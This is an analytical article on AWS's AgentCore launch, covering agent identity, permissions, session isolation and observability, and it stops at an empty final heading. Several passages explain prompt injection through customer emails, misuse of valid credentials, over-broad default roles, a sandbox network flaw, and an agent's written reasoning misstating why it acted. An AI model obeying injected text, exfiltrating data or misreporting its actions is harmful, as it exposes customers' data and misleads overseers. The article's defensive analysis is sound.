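# Swami Sivasubramanian's 2025 case for AI agents and the launch of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

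## The keynote and its argument that agents change computing

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of services that businesses use to run AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions towards a user's goal with limited human oversight. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched it on 16 July 2025 at the AWS Summit in New York. In the keynote, Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president for agentic AI, argued that agents change how people build and run software and how software interacts with the rest of the world. He presented AgentCore as a practical response to these changes.

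Sivasubramanian joined Amazon in 2005. He led the development of DynamoDB, a database service; SageMaker, which customers use to train and run machine-learning models; and Bedrock, which they use to rent models from several developers. He joined Amazon's senior leadership team in September 2023, according to Amazon's *Swami Sivasubramanian, Vice President of Agentic AI, AWS*, and from May 2022 to May 2025 he sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. In March 2025 the chief executive of AWS, Matt Garman, put him in charge of a new group for agentic AI. Garman wrote in an internal email that the field could become "the next multi-billion business for AWS", Reuters reported in *Amazon's AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI* (2025). The case Sivasubramanian made in New York four months later was largely for infrastructure, the field in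 which he has spent most of his career.

### What an agent is

AWS's launch post, *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2025), describes agents as working with limited human oversight. This distinguishes them from the two most similar kinds of software, chatbots and automated workflows.

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a lamp arrived broken. A chatbot explains the refund policy and leaves the customer to fill in the form. An ordinary automated workflow can pay the refund, but only by following rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as paying if the customer ticked "damaged" and the order cost less than $50. An agent receives the goal of settling the complaint and a set of tools, which are functions or services it can call to act or fetch data. The model proposes a first step, such as looking up the order. The surrounding program makes the call and returns the result to the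 model, which proposes another step. This repeats until the model signals that the job is complete or the program reaches a limit. The steps are not fixed in advance, so an agent may make three calls for one complaint and thirty for another, and it may send money to the wrong person.

Sivasubramanian stressed the same feature on stage, where he described systems that work out for themselves which tools a task needs, according to AWSInsider's report *Sorting Out the AWS AI Blitz at New York City Summit*. But Deepak Singh, another AWS vice president, told VentureBeat that "the line between an agent and an application is getting blurrier." A chatbot that searches the web before it answers, for example, already runs a short loop of this kind, though it only reads information. For a business, the important difference is probably how much the software can change before a person checks its work.

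### What AWS launched

AgentCore had seven services at launch.

| Service | What it does |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Runs the agent for up to eight hours at a time, with a separate computing environment for each user's session |
| Memory | Keeps context within a conversation and from one conversation to the next |
| Identity | Handles the agent's sign-in to the tools and data it needs |
| Gateway | Turns a company's existing program interfaces and services into tools that an agent can call |
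| Code Interpreter | Runs code that the agent writes, inside a sealed-off environment |
| Browser | Gives the agent a cloud-hosted web browser, for instance to fill in forms |
| Observability | Records the agent's steps and displays them on dashboards |

Customers can use the services separately or together, with any model, including models from outside AWS, and with common open-source frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. The July release was a preview, free to try until mid-September. AWS made the services generally available on 13 October (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2025).

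### The argument and its premises

"It's a tectonic change in a few dimensions," Sivasubramanian said of agents, according to Amazon's published account. He said that agents upend the way developers build software and bring new challenges in deploying and operating it. He added that they also change how software interacts with the world and how people interact with software, which he thought might matter most.

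Sivasubramanian then argues that companies can build a promising prototype but fail to put it into service because they lack the security, identity and monitoring systems that a prototype can do without. He says the old principles behind these systems still hold, but agents require new ways of implementing them. He therefore advises businesses to adopt a foundation that provides such systems for agents, and to start now.

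Of the three changes, the one in how software gets built has the most evidence. At the next New York summit, in June 2026, Sivasubramanian reported that teams behind Amazon's retail business were getting correct code into production 4.5 times faster at the median. He also said that AI-generated code changes were 95% accurate, which he put above the human baseline, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Swami Sivasubramanian's keynote at AWS Summit* (2026). By November, Amazon had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use, as Bishop reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (2026). Amazon would have had little reason to make that change unless heavy use of AI was already normal.

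But this evidence is about agents that write ordinary software. The keynote's claim also covers software made up of agents, like the one handling the broken lamp, and a business would need AgentCore for that second kind. Coding is a favourable case because automated tests catch many mistakes before they reach customers, while few office tasks have a similar check.

The claim about operation is less dramatic and seems sound. Operators of a conventional web shop can estimate how much computing a page view takes, but agents, Sivasubramanian wrote, "follow unpredictable execution paths", and their demands vary from one request to the next. Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, gives the example of business analysis: a human analyst sends a query, reads the answer and decides what to ask next, while an agent can send hundreds or thousands of queries at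 once. The novelty has limits, though, and Albertson (2026), in *Agents at the center*, quotes Garman as saying in December 2026 that "while the architecture of agents may be new, the underlying hardware is not".

As for how software interacts with the world, AWS had by then introduced ways for agents to buy other software through its online marketplace, a feature that would have seemed odd two years earlier. Garman told Furrier that "agents are customers" and "the super users of the cloud". This is good evidence that the users of cloud services are changing, but weaker evidence that the change is profitable, because heavy cloud use is revenue for AWS and a cost for the company running the agent.

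### Infrastructure or unreliability

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that prototypes stall because they lack infrastructure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025) describes the product as a way to overcome the barriers between proof of concept and production. A developer's prototype runs for one person, with that person's access rights, and if it crashes the developer restarts it. A bank's agent has thousands of users whose data must be kept separate, and someone must be able to reconstruct what it did. Building the infrastructure for this from scratch for each agent is slow and wasteful.

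Companies may instead have hesitated because the agents made mistakes, in which case better infrastructure would help only in part. In his post, Sivasubramanian called AgentCore Runtime highly reliable because it saves its progress at checkpoints and can recover from interruptions. Reliability in this sense protects the lamp complaint against a server failure halfway through, but it doesn't prevent an agent that runs without interruption from refunding the wrong order.

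Judging by AWS's own figures, errors of the second kind seem to have been common enough to matter. In December 2025 the company announced Nova Act, a service for agents that work in web browsers, and reported 90% reliability on business workflows. Chiang, in *Think in Context*, a set of notes on Sivasubramanian's keynote that month, called this a turning point for automation in production. If the figure means the share of workflows that an agent completes correctly, a company that runs 1,000 a day still has about 100 failures to find and repair, which may be tolerable for some tasks but not for others.

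The two explanations partly overlap, because infrastructure can make an unreliable agent usable. Tight permissions limit the damage a mistake can do, and good records let staff find the mistake. This is the best defence of Sivasubramanian's premise, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his. Infrastructure was one obstacle, and removing it makes the other, the unreliability of agents, less harmful.

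Later events fit the narrower version. In June 2026, eleven months after the launch, Sivasubramanian said that many companies' agents were still "stuck between prototype and production". He gave much the same reason, that teams were rebuilding basics such as authentication (establishing who is making a request), memory and tool access. Perhaps AgentCore had not reached those teams yet. In December, though, Garman attributed the difficulty to the agents' behaviour. If people cannot trust agents to behave as expected, he said, "you are only going to use them for small tasks." A day later Sivasubramanian blamed data systems for companies' trouble getting results from AI in production, and told the audience "your database is the new bottleneck", as Albertson reported in *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* (2026). All these diagnoses may be partly right,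 but each came with a new AWS product that addressed it.

### Old fundamentals and four principles

Sivasubramanian made the fuller case on the day of the keynote in a post for the AWS Machine Learning Blog, *Enabling customers to deliver production-ready AI agents at scale*. He organised it around four principles:

1. Embrace agility as a competitive edge. Nobody can predict which models will be best, so companies should build systems in which they can swap models and frameworks.
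2. Evolve fundamentals for the agentic era. Security, reliability, identity and the rest still matter, but their implementation has to change.
3. Deliver superior outcomes with model choice and data. A company should pick, and if necessary adapt, a model for each use and connect it to the company's own data.
4. Deploy solutions that transform experiences. Businesses can buy ready-made agents as well as build their own.

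The principles also organise the day's announcements. AgentCore falls under the first two. The third covers tools for customising Amazon's Nova models and a cheaper way to store data for AI search, and the fourth covers a marketplace for agents.

The second principle is the most substantive. On identity, Sivasubramanian argued that a company must now manage permissions for the agent as well as for the user it serves. On observability, which means recording enough of a system's steps to see what it did and diagnose why, he predicted a move from periodic audits to "constant supervision". Both examples fit his claim that old aims now need new methods.

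The premise is harder to accept in full. Much of traditional software practice assumes that engineers can review a program before release and expect it to behave the same way afterwards. Engineers can predict only part of an agent's behaviour by reviewing its code, because the model determines the rest as it runs. A company can pursue every traditional aim and still have no established method for judging whether the agent's next decision will be sensible.

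### Whether to start now

Sivasubramanian wrote that his most important advice was to "start now". He told companies to choose one specific business problem and learn from the results rather than wait for all the answers. He wrote that the most successful organisations are those that have begun this cycle.

This is in tension with his own list of difficulties, which includes unpredictable execution, new security problems and identity models that "must evolve". The two are compatible if the first project is small and its errors are easy to reverse. A company learns things from a live trial that it cannot learn by waiting, and a trial that drafts replies for staff to approve risks little. But in the same post Sivasubramanian also promised systems "that can be trusted with your most critical business processes", and for those the difficulties are a reason to go slowly. His evidence does not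 settle the matter either. Successful companies did start at some point, but so did companies whose projects failed, which keynotes seldom feature.

The research firm Forrester reported a more guarded version of the argument in *AWS Makes Agentic Push At AWS Summit New York City 2025* (2025). AWS and its consulting partners told the firm that agents are "not for everyone (or everything)". Forrester still thought that companies that ignored the "incomplete and imperfect" technology risked falling behind.

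AWS gains if customers take the advice. It charges for AgentCore by use, with no minimum fee, so it earns money when an agent runs, whether or not the agent succeeds. At the launch prices in VentureBeat, an agent that kept one processor and two gigabytes of memory busy for eight hours would have cost about 87 cents, before any charge for the model. A trial is therefore cheap, which strengthens the case for starting. AWS also benefits from supporting every model, because it can sell the computing whichever one the customer prefers. Forrester saw a competitive motive, describing AgentCore as an attempt to correct a perceived imbalance between AWS and its main rivals in agents.

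A company that sells infrastructure tends to notice missing infrastructure, and has less reason to discuss at length the cases where a customer should not use an agent. This helps explain the keynote's emphasis, but it does not make the diagnosis false.

### Adoption since the launch

In July 2025, analysts were cautious about demand. Forrester noted the "relatively modest take-up" of agents so far. Constellation Research expected adoption by large companies to trail both the technology and the marketing. It also reported that Sivasubramanian forecast billions of agents working alongside people and acknowledged that companies were nervous about moving from experiments to critical business processes. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's AWS has joined the AI agent craze*, wrote that the real work of showing large companies how to use agents was only beginning.

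The first customers were at an early stage. Amazon announced that Itaú Unibanco, Innovaccer, Boomi, Epsilon and Box were "already building with AgentCore". In his AWS post, Sivasubramanian said the same five companies were "already experimenting" with it.

By October 2025 customers had downloaded the AgentCore software development kit more than a million times, according to AWS, whose figure Constellation Research repeated in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available*. Downloads are a better measure of interest than of use, since one developer may download a kit many times and never put an agent into service. Sivasubramanian gave a better indication of use in June 2026, when he said that agents on AgentCore were performing 15 times as many tasks as six months before, a doubling roughly every seven weeks. He gave no starting figure, however, so the growth could be from a small base, and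 a count of tasks does not show how many of them went well.

Some of the savings he cited were modest for the companies involved. GoDaddy, which sells website names and hosting, eliminated 15,000 hours of manual work a year with Amazon Quick, an AI assistant for office work. That is about seven and a half full-time jobs, at 2,000 hours a year each.

Ahead of re:Invent, AWS's main annual conference, Amazon (2026) said that 2025 had introduced the concept of agents and that 2026 was the year organisations used them to run real operations. Sivasubramanian, vice president for agentic AI and emerging technologies, gave one of the conference's keynotes on 2 December 2026. Its advertised subject, according to AWS's *Keynotes*, was still how to get agents into production.

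Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, said at the conference that over the past year customers had been "taking their existing processes and just shoving AI and agents into it", without getting much better results. Millward reports both the remark and White's remedy, which is to redesign the business process around what agents can do, in *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026). White's account partly supports Constellation's expectation of a lag. It also adds an obstacle that received little attention in the July 2025 argument, since a company can have all seven services and still run an agent inside a process designed for people. At the same conference, AWS introduced a certification for consulting firms that can bring agents into production within 45 to 90 days.

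## Identity and permissions for agents that act for others

Ordinary business software checks an employee's rights before opening a customer's record, and it performs only the actions built into it. An agent chooses its own steps, which is why Sivasubramanian wrote in his AWS post that "traditional identity models must evolve" to cover the agent's permissions as well as the user's. The two sets of permissions should often differ. For example, an agent that books travel for a payroll manager doesn't need her access to every salary in the company.

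### Authentication, authorization and acting for a user

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. For example, if the agent dealing with the broken lamp asks the payment system for a $40 refund, authentication confirms that the request comes from that agent, working for a particular member of staff. Authorization determines whether the agent may issue refunds, and up to what amount. A company can identify an agent correctly and still make the serious mistake of allowing it to refund any sum to anyone.

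AgentCore Identity identifies the agent and passes the user's authority from one system to another, but people still have to set the limits on what the agent can do.

An agent uses the user's permissions when it acts for a user and its own when it acts by itself. AgentCore supports both through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize software to act for them in another service, within stated limits and without sharing a password. The "three-legged" form involves the user, the agent and the outside service. In the "two-legged" form, the agent signs in to the service under its own identity, as an agent that compiles a nightly stock report might.

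AWS describes agents of the second kind as acting "by themselves with pre-authorized user consent". The phrase fits an agent that works unattended with permission its user gave earlier, but it fits two-legged OAuth less well, because there an administrator grants the agent access and no user consents. The people whose data the agent reads may not know it exists.

### How AgentCore Identity works

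AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* follows a user who asks an agent in a web application to schedule a meeting in Google Calendar. The developer prepares for this by creating a workload identity, which is an identifier that belongs to the agent itself, and by entering the details under which Google knows the application. The process then runs as follows:

1. The user signs in through the company's existing identity provider, the system that already holds its accounts, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. The provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves the sign-in for a limited time.
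2. The user asks for the meeting, and the application passes the request and the token to the agent.
3. The agent presents the user's token to AgentCore Identity, which checks its signature and expiry date. AgentCore Identity then issues a second token, which belongs to the agent but works only in connection with that user.
4. On the first occasion the agent has no permission from Google. The application sends the user to Google's own page, where the user signs in and consents to a scope, meaning a stated range of actions.
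5. Google issues a third token, which represents the user. AgentCore Identity encrypts it and stores it in a vault under both the agent's identifier and the user's.
6. The agent uses its own token to fetch the Google token from the vault, and then adds the meeting to the calendar.

When the user asks for another meeting the next day, the agent can skip the fourth and fifth steps. The double label in the vault provides much of the protection, because it stops other agents from fetching the Google token and stops the same agent from fetching it while working for somebody else.

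Giving the agent a separate identity also helps because if it signed in as the user, the company's logs would show the user doing everything. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* contrasts its approach with "applications masquerading as users".

AWS has described two ways of replacing expired access tokens. According to the launch post, AgentCore Identity prompts the user to authorize the agent again. In the calendar example, the agent instead uses a refresh token, which is also stored in the vault, to get a new access token without prompting the user. The user's consent can therefore outlast the original access token, and the user may not see another prompt for a long time, depending on how long the outside service accepts the refresh token.

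### Gateway's two checks

AgentCore Gateway, the service that supplies an agent's tools, handles authentication separately for incoming requests and outgoing connections. It verifies who is calling the gateway and presents whatever credentials the target system requires. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs* lists AWS credentials, OAuth and API keys among the methods Gateway supports. An API key is a secret string that usually identifies an application rather than the person using it.

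The separation is useful because an agent and the resource it needs often use different sign-in systems. An agent might have an Okta token but need an order database that accepts only AWS credentials. Gateway can check the token and supply the credentials, so the developer does not have to put them in the agent's code.

Gateway's own role can also have permissions that are too wide. If Gateway uses that role to connect to the database, every request arrives under the same identity, whichever user made it. A strict check on incoming requests then does little to limit what data comes back. AWS tells customers to narrow the gateway's role as well as the agent's.

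In November 2026, AWS added finer controls on incoming requests. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a company can now accept or refuse a request to Gateway based on details in the caller's token, such as the user, issuer or scope. It can also limit access to AgentCore resources across the whole organisation, including for requests from outside it. Before that, an administrator who wanted the same limit everywhere had to change each resource individually.

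### The customer-support agent

The launch post applies these ideas to an agent that answers customers' emails. One tool finds the customer number for an email address, another fetches that customer's orders, and a third looks up product information. In the demonstration, a customer who has bought a smartphone, a charger and a cover asks whether the charger will work in Europe and how to remove the cover. The agent finds customer 123 and the order, reads that the charger accepts 100 to 240 volts and comes with a European adapter, and drafts a reply for the support team.

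The order tool accepts any customer number the model supplies. If the model sent the wrong number, a real order system might return another customer's purchases. AWS acknowledges that without identity controls, the agent's access to internal tools "always uses the same access level". How much the controls help depends on whose authority the agent acts under.

| How the agent connects to the order system | Whose orders it could fetch |
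|---|---|
| One shared credential for every request | Any customer's |
| A token for the employee handling the email | Those of any customer the employee may look up |
| A token for the customer, who has signed in to the shop | That customer's only, if the order system enforces the limit |

AWS's example is closest to the middle row, since the agent prepares drafts for staff. Support staff can often open any customer's record, and when they can, so can an agent acting for them. The last row would be much safer, but someone who sends an email has not signed in to anything. The sender's address is weak evidence of identity because it can be forged. AWS says support staff need to check that an email is valid before they answer it, but the prototype has no tool for this.

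The controls are more useful for keeping the agent away from unrelated systems. At the start of the demonstration, the agent's AWS role needs permission only to call a model. An agent with only that permission could not open the payroll database even if it badly misread an email, and it could not issue a refund unless someone gave it a payment tool.

The prototype's written instructions also tell the model not to mention the customer's number in the reply. A model will probably obey most of the time, but the instruction doesn't enforce a limit as a permission would. A developer who needed certainty could write a single tool that takes the email address and returns the orders, so that the model never receives the number.

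### Valid credentials and bad actions

An agent can misuse access that it legitimately holds. In the support example, the customer's email goes into the model's prompt, so a hostile sender could add a request for other customers' orders, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model followed it, every call to the order system would still carry a valid token from the right agent. The identity checks would pass, as they would if the agent requested those orders by mistake.

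The best protection in AWS's example is probably the employee who reads the draft before sending it. Narrow permissions reduce the harm when no one reads the draft, but they don't prevent an agent from using a permission foolishly. A company needs rules on individual actions for that, and those rules only cover the mistakes it foresaw.

The outside service also limits how narrow a permission can be. In the calendar example, the agent receives Google's scope for calendar events, which lets it view and edit events. The user wanted one new meeting, but the agent could also move or delete existing ones. AgentCore Identity can store and deliver the permission safely, but only Google can offer a narrower one.

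Stored consent spares users repeated prompts, which AWS says cause "consent fatigue". It also has some security value, because people who see the same prompt twenty times a day stop reading it. But a user who gives an agent permission in March to arrange a meeting cannot judge what it will do with the same permission in June, perhaps with a newer model behind it.

Expiry dates are a poor remedy because they prompt the person again after a set time, whether the agent is about to read one appointment or cancel fifty. Asking again before actions that are costly or hard to undo would make better use of the person's attention. Developers can build this, but they have to decide for themselves which actions qualify.

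A third difficulty arises when a user lets an agent act on a website that hasn't agreed to it. OAuth largely avoids this because the service takes part. Google shows the consent page, issues the token and can withdraw it later. But AWS's support agent also has AgentCore Browser, for sites that offer no programming interface. On those sites, an agent can fill in the same forms as a person, possibly without the site owner's knowledge or against the site's terms.

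Users can fairly argue that they are entitled to help with anything they could do by hand. Website owners can reply that automated visits cost them money and make fraud harder to spot. If agents identified themselves, owners could decide whether to allow them, although some would use this to block competitors' agents. AgentCore Identity can show that an agent had its user's permission, but it cannot supply the website owner's permission.

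Sometimes it is hard to tell even who is acting. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, considers coding agents that run on an engineer's laptop. A company may want to know whether the engineer or the agent deleted something from its AWS account. Steele divides the task into detecting that an agent is at work, proving this to the identity provider, and getting the information into CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. A recent AWS feature solves the last part.

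Steele considers the first part fairly easy too, because coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex label the commands they run with a session number. He observes that agents are "generally not malicious" and do not hide. The labels are good enough for tracing accidents, which may be most of what a company needs. They are much less reliable against an attacker, who could remove them and pass the agent's work off as the engineer's.

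### Fine-grained permissions in practice

Sivasubramanian promised "temporary, fine-grained permissions", and AWS wrote of "just-enough access" in its FAQ. An agent gets its permissions for AWS's own resources from a role, a named set of permissions in AWS's Identity and Access Management system (IAM). Somebody has to write that role, though AWS said that one command in the starter toolkit, a set of command-line tools for getting an agent running quickly, could create it automatically.

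Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the toolkit's default role gave agents far broader access to a customer's account than they needed. As of April 2026, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* warned that the policies its command-line tool created were for development and testing and were "not suitable for production environments".

The warning is clear, but a team that has just got its prototype running has little reason to change the role, since removing a permission may break a working agent. AWS sold AgentCore as a quick way to get from prototype to production, and a team that moves quickly can easily carry the prototype's permissions into production.

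AWS can reasonably say in its defence that it cannot know in advance what a customer's agent will need. By December 2026 AWS had reworded the warning to cover broad deployment permissions in general, and it told customers that "there isn't one least-privilege policy that applies to every project". Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs.

AWS suggests that customers derive a narrower role from logs of what the agent has used, and set a limit that the role's permissions cannot exceed even if someone later edits the role. The limit is sound advice. The log-based method works best for software that behaves the same way each week. An agent may need an unusual tool once a month, and a role based on two weeks of logs would block it. Customers also cannot tell from a log whether the agent should have made a call.

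The same documentation shows a gap in the sign-in process. In the calendar example, AgentCore Identity checks the user's token before it issues one to the agent. But AWS also offers a call that takes a user's identifier as plain text and issues the agent's token without verifying anything with the identity provider. If a bug or an attacker changed the text, the agent could receive a token for the wrong user. AWS advises customers to block this call in production wherever their application has verified tokens. However, the sample role for running an agent, a few paragraphs later, allows the call, so a developer who copied it without reading the advice would allow the call too.

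### Separate identities in IAM

At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS previewed a way to give each agent an identity within IAM itself. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), companies had often let several programs share one role, so an attacker who broke into one gained the access of all. The new feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. AWS compares a running program's environment with a template of what it should look like and issues a short-lived credential if the two match. The preview supports AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore Gateway and Amazon's service for running software in containers.

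A credential issued as a signed token lasts an hour at most. One issued as a certificate lasts 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten that to as little as one hour, 林 reports. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, though perhaps by less than one might expect, because an agent can make hundreds of calls in a few minutes, and the default certificate would outlast the eight hours that Runtime could run an agent at launch.

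The larger uncertainty is what each identity will be allowed to do. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's permissions, "whatever label its identity carries". If companies attach the old roles to the new identities, they will have better records of which agent did what but face the same risk as before.

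AWS says it aims to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". KBY Technologies calls this least privilege, but that seems too generous, because the aim only sets an upper limit, which is very high for an agent working for a system administrator. An agent handling a support request needs only one customer's orders, even if the employee it works for can see the orders of a million customers.

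Neha Rungta, director of applied science in AWS Identity, set a stricter standard at the same conference. "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," she said, as Albertson reported. This is difficult because someone must choose the permissions before the plan exists. An administrator who allows only the predictable steps will block some legitimate work, but allowing for every plan the agent might make will mean writing a broad role again.

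## Isolating agents and recording what they do

Permissions determine which systems an agent can access, but one agent may serve thousands of people at once, each with data the others should not see. In his AWS launch post, Sivasubramanian wrote that AgentCore Runtime's separate environment for each session "helps prevent data leaks across agents". This claim is sound within fairly narrow limits, but his prediction that "constant supervision" will replace periodic audits is harder to defend.

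### One virtual machine per session

A conventional web server often handles many users in the same program and relies on the programmer's fixed code to keep their data apart. This is riskier with an agent, which may write and run its own code. Runtime therefore puts each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor capacity, memory and files. Many microVMs can share a physical computer, but the boundary between them stays the same whatever the agent does.

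Suppose two customers complain about broken lamps at the same time. The shop's application sends the complaints to Runtime under different session identifiers, and Runtime starts a microVM for each. When the first customer adds a detail ten minutes later, the application reuses that customer's identifier, so the message reaches the same microVM, where the agent still has the earlier conversation. By default, Runtime shuts a microVM down after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, and then wipes its memory, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. If the customer returns the next day under the same identifier, Runtime starts a new microVM, which can run for up to eight hours.

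Wiping the microVM protects customers, but by default it also erases anything the agent kept in memory or on disk, including unfinished work. Sivasubramanian promised checkpoints and recovery, but a developer who wants the agent to resume has to either configure session storage (a folder that survives the shutdown) or save the important facts in AgentCore Memory.

If the machine fails after the agent has paid a refund but before it has saved a record of the payment, the restarted agent may pay again. Developers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment system rejects the duplicate.

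### Leaks that separate machines do not stop

The business that deploys the agent, not AWS, is responsible for matching sessions with users. If a bug in the shop's application gave the second customer the first customer's identifier, the second customer's message would arrive in the first customer's microVM. The agent could then answer from the wrong conversation, even though the isolation was working as AWS designed it.

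Data also leaves the microVM in ordinary use, because AgentCore Memory keeps data after the session ends and several agents can share a memory store. In AWS's launch demonstration, the developer stores each fact under the user's identifier. Code that searched under the wrong identifier could return another person's facts, even if Runtime had kept the two users' sessions separate.

Two newer options complicate this boundary. The first, described in AWS's *microVMs*, starts each session from a snapshot, a saved copy of the agent that is ready to run. Sessions start faster, but anything the agent loads before the snapshot appears in every session that uses it, so developers have to keep personal data out of the start-up code. The second, runtime instances, lets several agents work in one runtime and share a session for up to 14 days, according to *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock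 agents* (Tarre, 2026). It suits agents that collaborate closely or need graphics processors, according to InfoQ (2026), while microVMs remain the default for short tasks. Sharing a session probably gives a misled agent more data to misuse.

### What an agent can reach outside its session

Keeping users apart does not limit where an agent can send data. An agent running in its own microVM could still post its user's order history to a public website if it had internet access and a malicious email misled it.

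At the launch, Runtime offered only managed internet access. By October 2025, AWS had made all the AgentCore services work with a virtual private cloud, a section of its network whose connections the customer controls. A customer can use this to let an agent contact the order database and little else. But AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists configuring the network and preventing prompt injection among the customer's responsibilities. AWS also warns that any code inside a microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's role. Isolating a session would therefore not narrow the overly broad default role that Unit 42 found.

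In March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported that AgentCore's code sandbox was less isolated from outside networks than AWS had advertised. AWS at first called the behaviour intended and changed its documentation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. That change could only have helped customers who reread the documentation. In April, BeyondTrust reported that AWS had fixed the problem.

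### One request as a trace

AgentCore Observability organises its records into three levels. A session covers a conversation, a trace covers one request and the response to it, and a span covers a single step, with its start time, end time and outcome. AWS's *Understand observability for agentic resources in AgentCore* explains that spans can contain smaller spans. An engineer can therefore start with the whole request and work down to the step that failed.

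The customer-support email about a charger and a phone cover might produce the trace below. The table leaves out the model calls between the tool calls.

| Span | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | The customer's email | The draft reply |
| First model call | The email and a list of tools | A request to look up the customer |
| Customer lookup | me@example.net | Customer 123 |
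| Order lookup | Customer 123 | Order 1234, dated 7 June 2025 |
| Product information | Charger and cover | Voltage, plug adapters and how to remove the cover |
| Last model call | All the results | The text of the reply |

If the model had looked up the orders of customer 132, the trace would show the wrong number just below the right one, and an engineer who opened it could find the mistake quickly. But engineers would see no reason to open it on the dashboards, which track the number of sessions, latency (how long a response takes), token use (the amount of text the model processes) and error rates. These would all look normal if a tool promptly returned the wrong customer's orders.

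AWS's *Get started with AgentCore Observability* says that agents deployed to Runtime with AWS's command-line tool report their spans automatically, while agents hosted elsewhere need an extra software library. The records follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. A company can view them in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, or export them to products such as Datadog and Langfuse, which helps if it already monitors other software there.

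Traces also partly undo the privacy that session isolation provides. Runtime wipes the microVM, but the trace may keep the customer's email address, order and reply, and one log can hold traces from thousands of customers. Anyone with access to that log can read data that the microVMs kept separate. AWS advises developers to filter out sensitive data, but the more a company removes, the less it can check. AWS's own service for scoring agents needs the prompts, the replies and the tools' inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Telemetry setup and delivery*.

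### The 1% setting

One command in AWS's launch walkthrough sets a "desired sampling percentage" to 1. A reader could easily take this to mean that AgentCore records only one request in a hundred. If it did, constant supervision would be impossible.

The setting controls the percentage of spans that CloudWatch indexes as trace summaries, which make some kinds of search and analysis easier. CloudWatch stores every span it receives as a log entry, whatever the percentage. According to AWS's *Enable transaction search*, the default is 1%, which is free, and customers can still see complete traces for all the spans CloudWatch has received. Classmethod's *I investigated whether the Trace indexing rate of Transaction Search* supports this with a test in which traces from another AWS service remained searchable with indexing at 0%.

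A different setting, head sampling, determines whether the system records a request at all. Take an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day:

- With head sampling at 100% and indexing at 1%, the company keeps all 10,000 traces and gets summaries of roughly 100.
- With head sampling at 5%, it keeps about 500 traces, and the other 9,500 requests leave none.

A company that needs a full audit trail should therefore check head sampling, which AWS's *Ingesting spans for complete visibility* recommends setting to 100%.

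### Whether recording amounts to supervision

Even complete records are of little use for supervision if nobody reads them. At one minute per trace, reading 10,000 traces would take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. Few companies would pay for that, so most traces will probably go unread unless a customer complains. In its security guidance, AWS tells customers to "periodically review logs" for unauthorized access attempts, which sounds much like the periodic auditing that Sivasubramanian expected companies to leave behind. AWS also recommends alarms, which run constantly but respond only to conditions that somebody has defined in advance.

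Traces are also a poor guide to why an agent acted. In AWS's *Make agents a reality with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Sivasubramanian wrote that companies need "complete visibility into the reasoning and actions of agents". AWS's later *Introducing the agent performance loop* claimed that the company's traces capture every "reasoning step". A trace can store the reasoning a model writes out, but that text is itself model output and may omit or misstate what led to the decision. If an agent refunds the wrong order and writes that the customer asked for it, the trace is good evidence that the refund happened but weak evidence of why the agent issued it.

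The trace preserves the original input, but an engineer can learn more about why the agent issued the wrong refund by changing that input and running the request again. She might remove one sentence from the customer's email and see whether the error disappears. She would need to run both the original and edited versions several times and compare the results, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

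The record of a refund is complete only after the payment system responds, and by then the money may be gone. Vivek Singh, a senior product manager for AgentCore, said companies need to see each step and "also stop unsafe actions before they happen", according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Stopping such actions requires a control that acts before the tool call. A quick alarm is more useful against errors that build up slowly. If an agent starts sending bad replies at nine in the morning, an alarm at ten could prevent most of the day's damage.

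Sivasubramanian's defenders can fairly reply that serious supervision requires records. Without them, a company could not work out which customers had received a wrong answer, find the faulty step or show an auditor what its agent had done. According to AWS, Cohere Health, whose software helps health plans judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, considered AgentCore's audit trails essential. Grupo Elfa, a Brazilian distributor, uses Observability for agents that help its sales team with thousands of price quotes a day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* reported that Grupo Elfa could trace all its agents' decisions and had halved the time it took to resolve problems.

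These are a vendor's accounts of its customers, but the benefit is believable because traces are most useful for finding faults. Accountability also requires the company to decide who answers for the agent's mistakes.

### Automatic scoring

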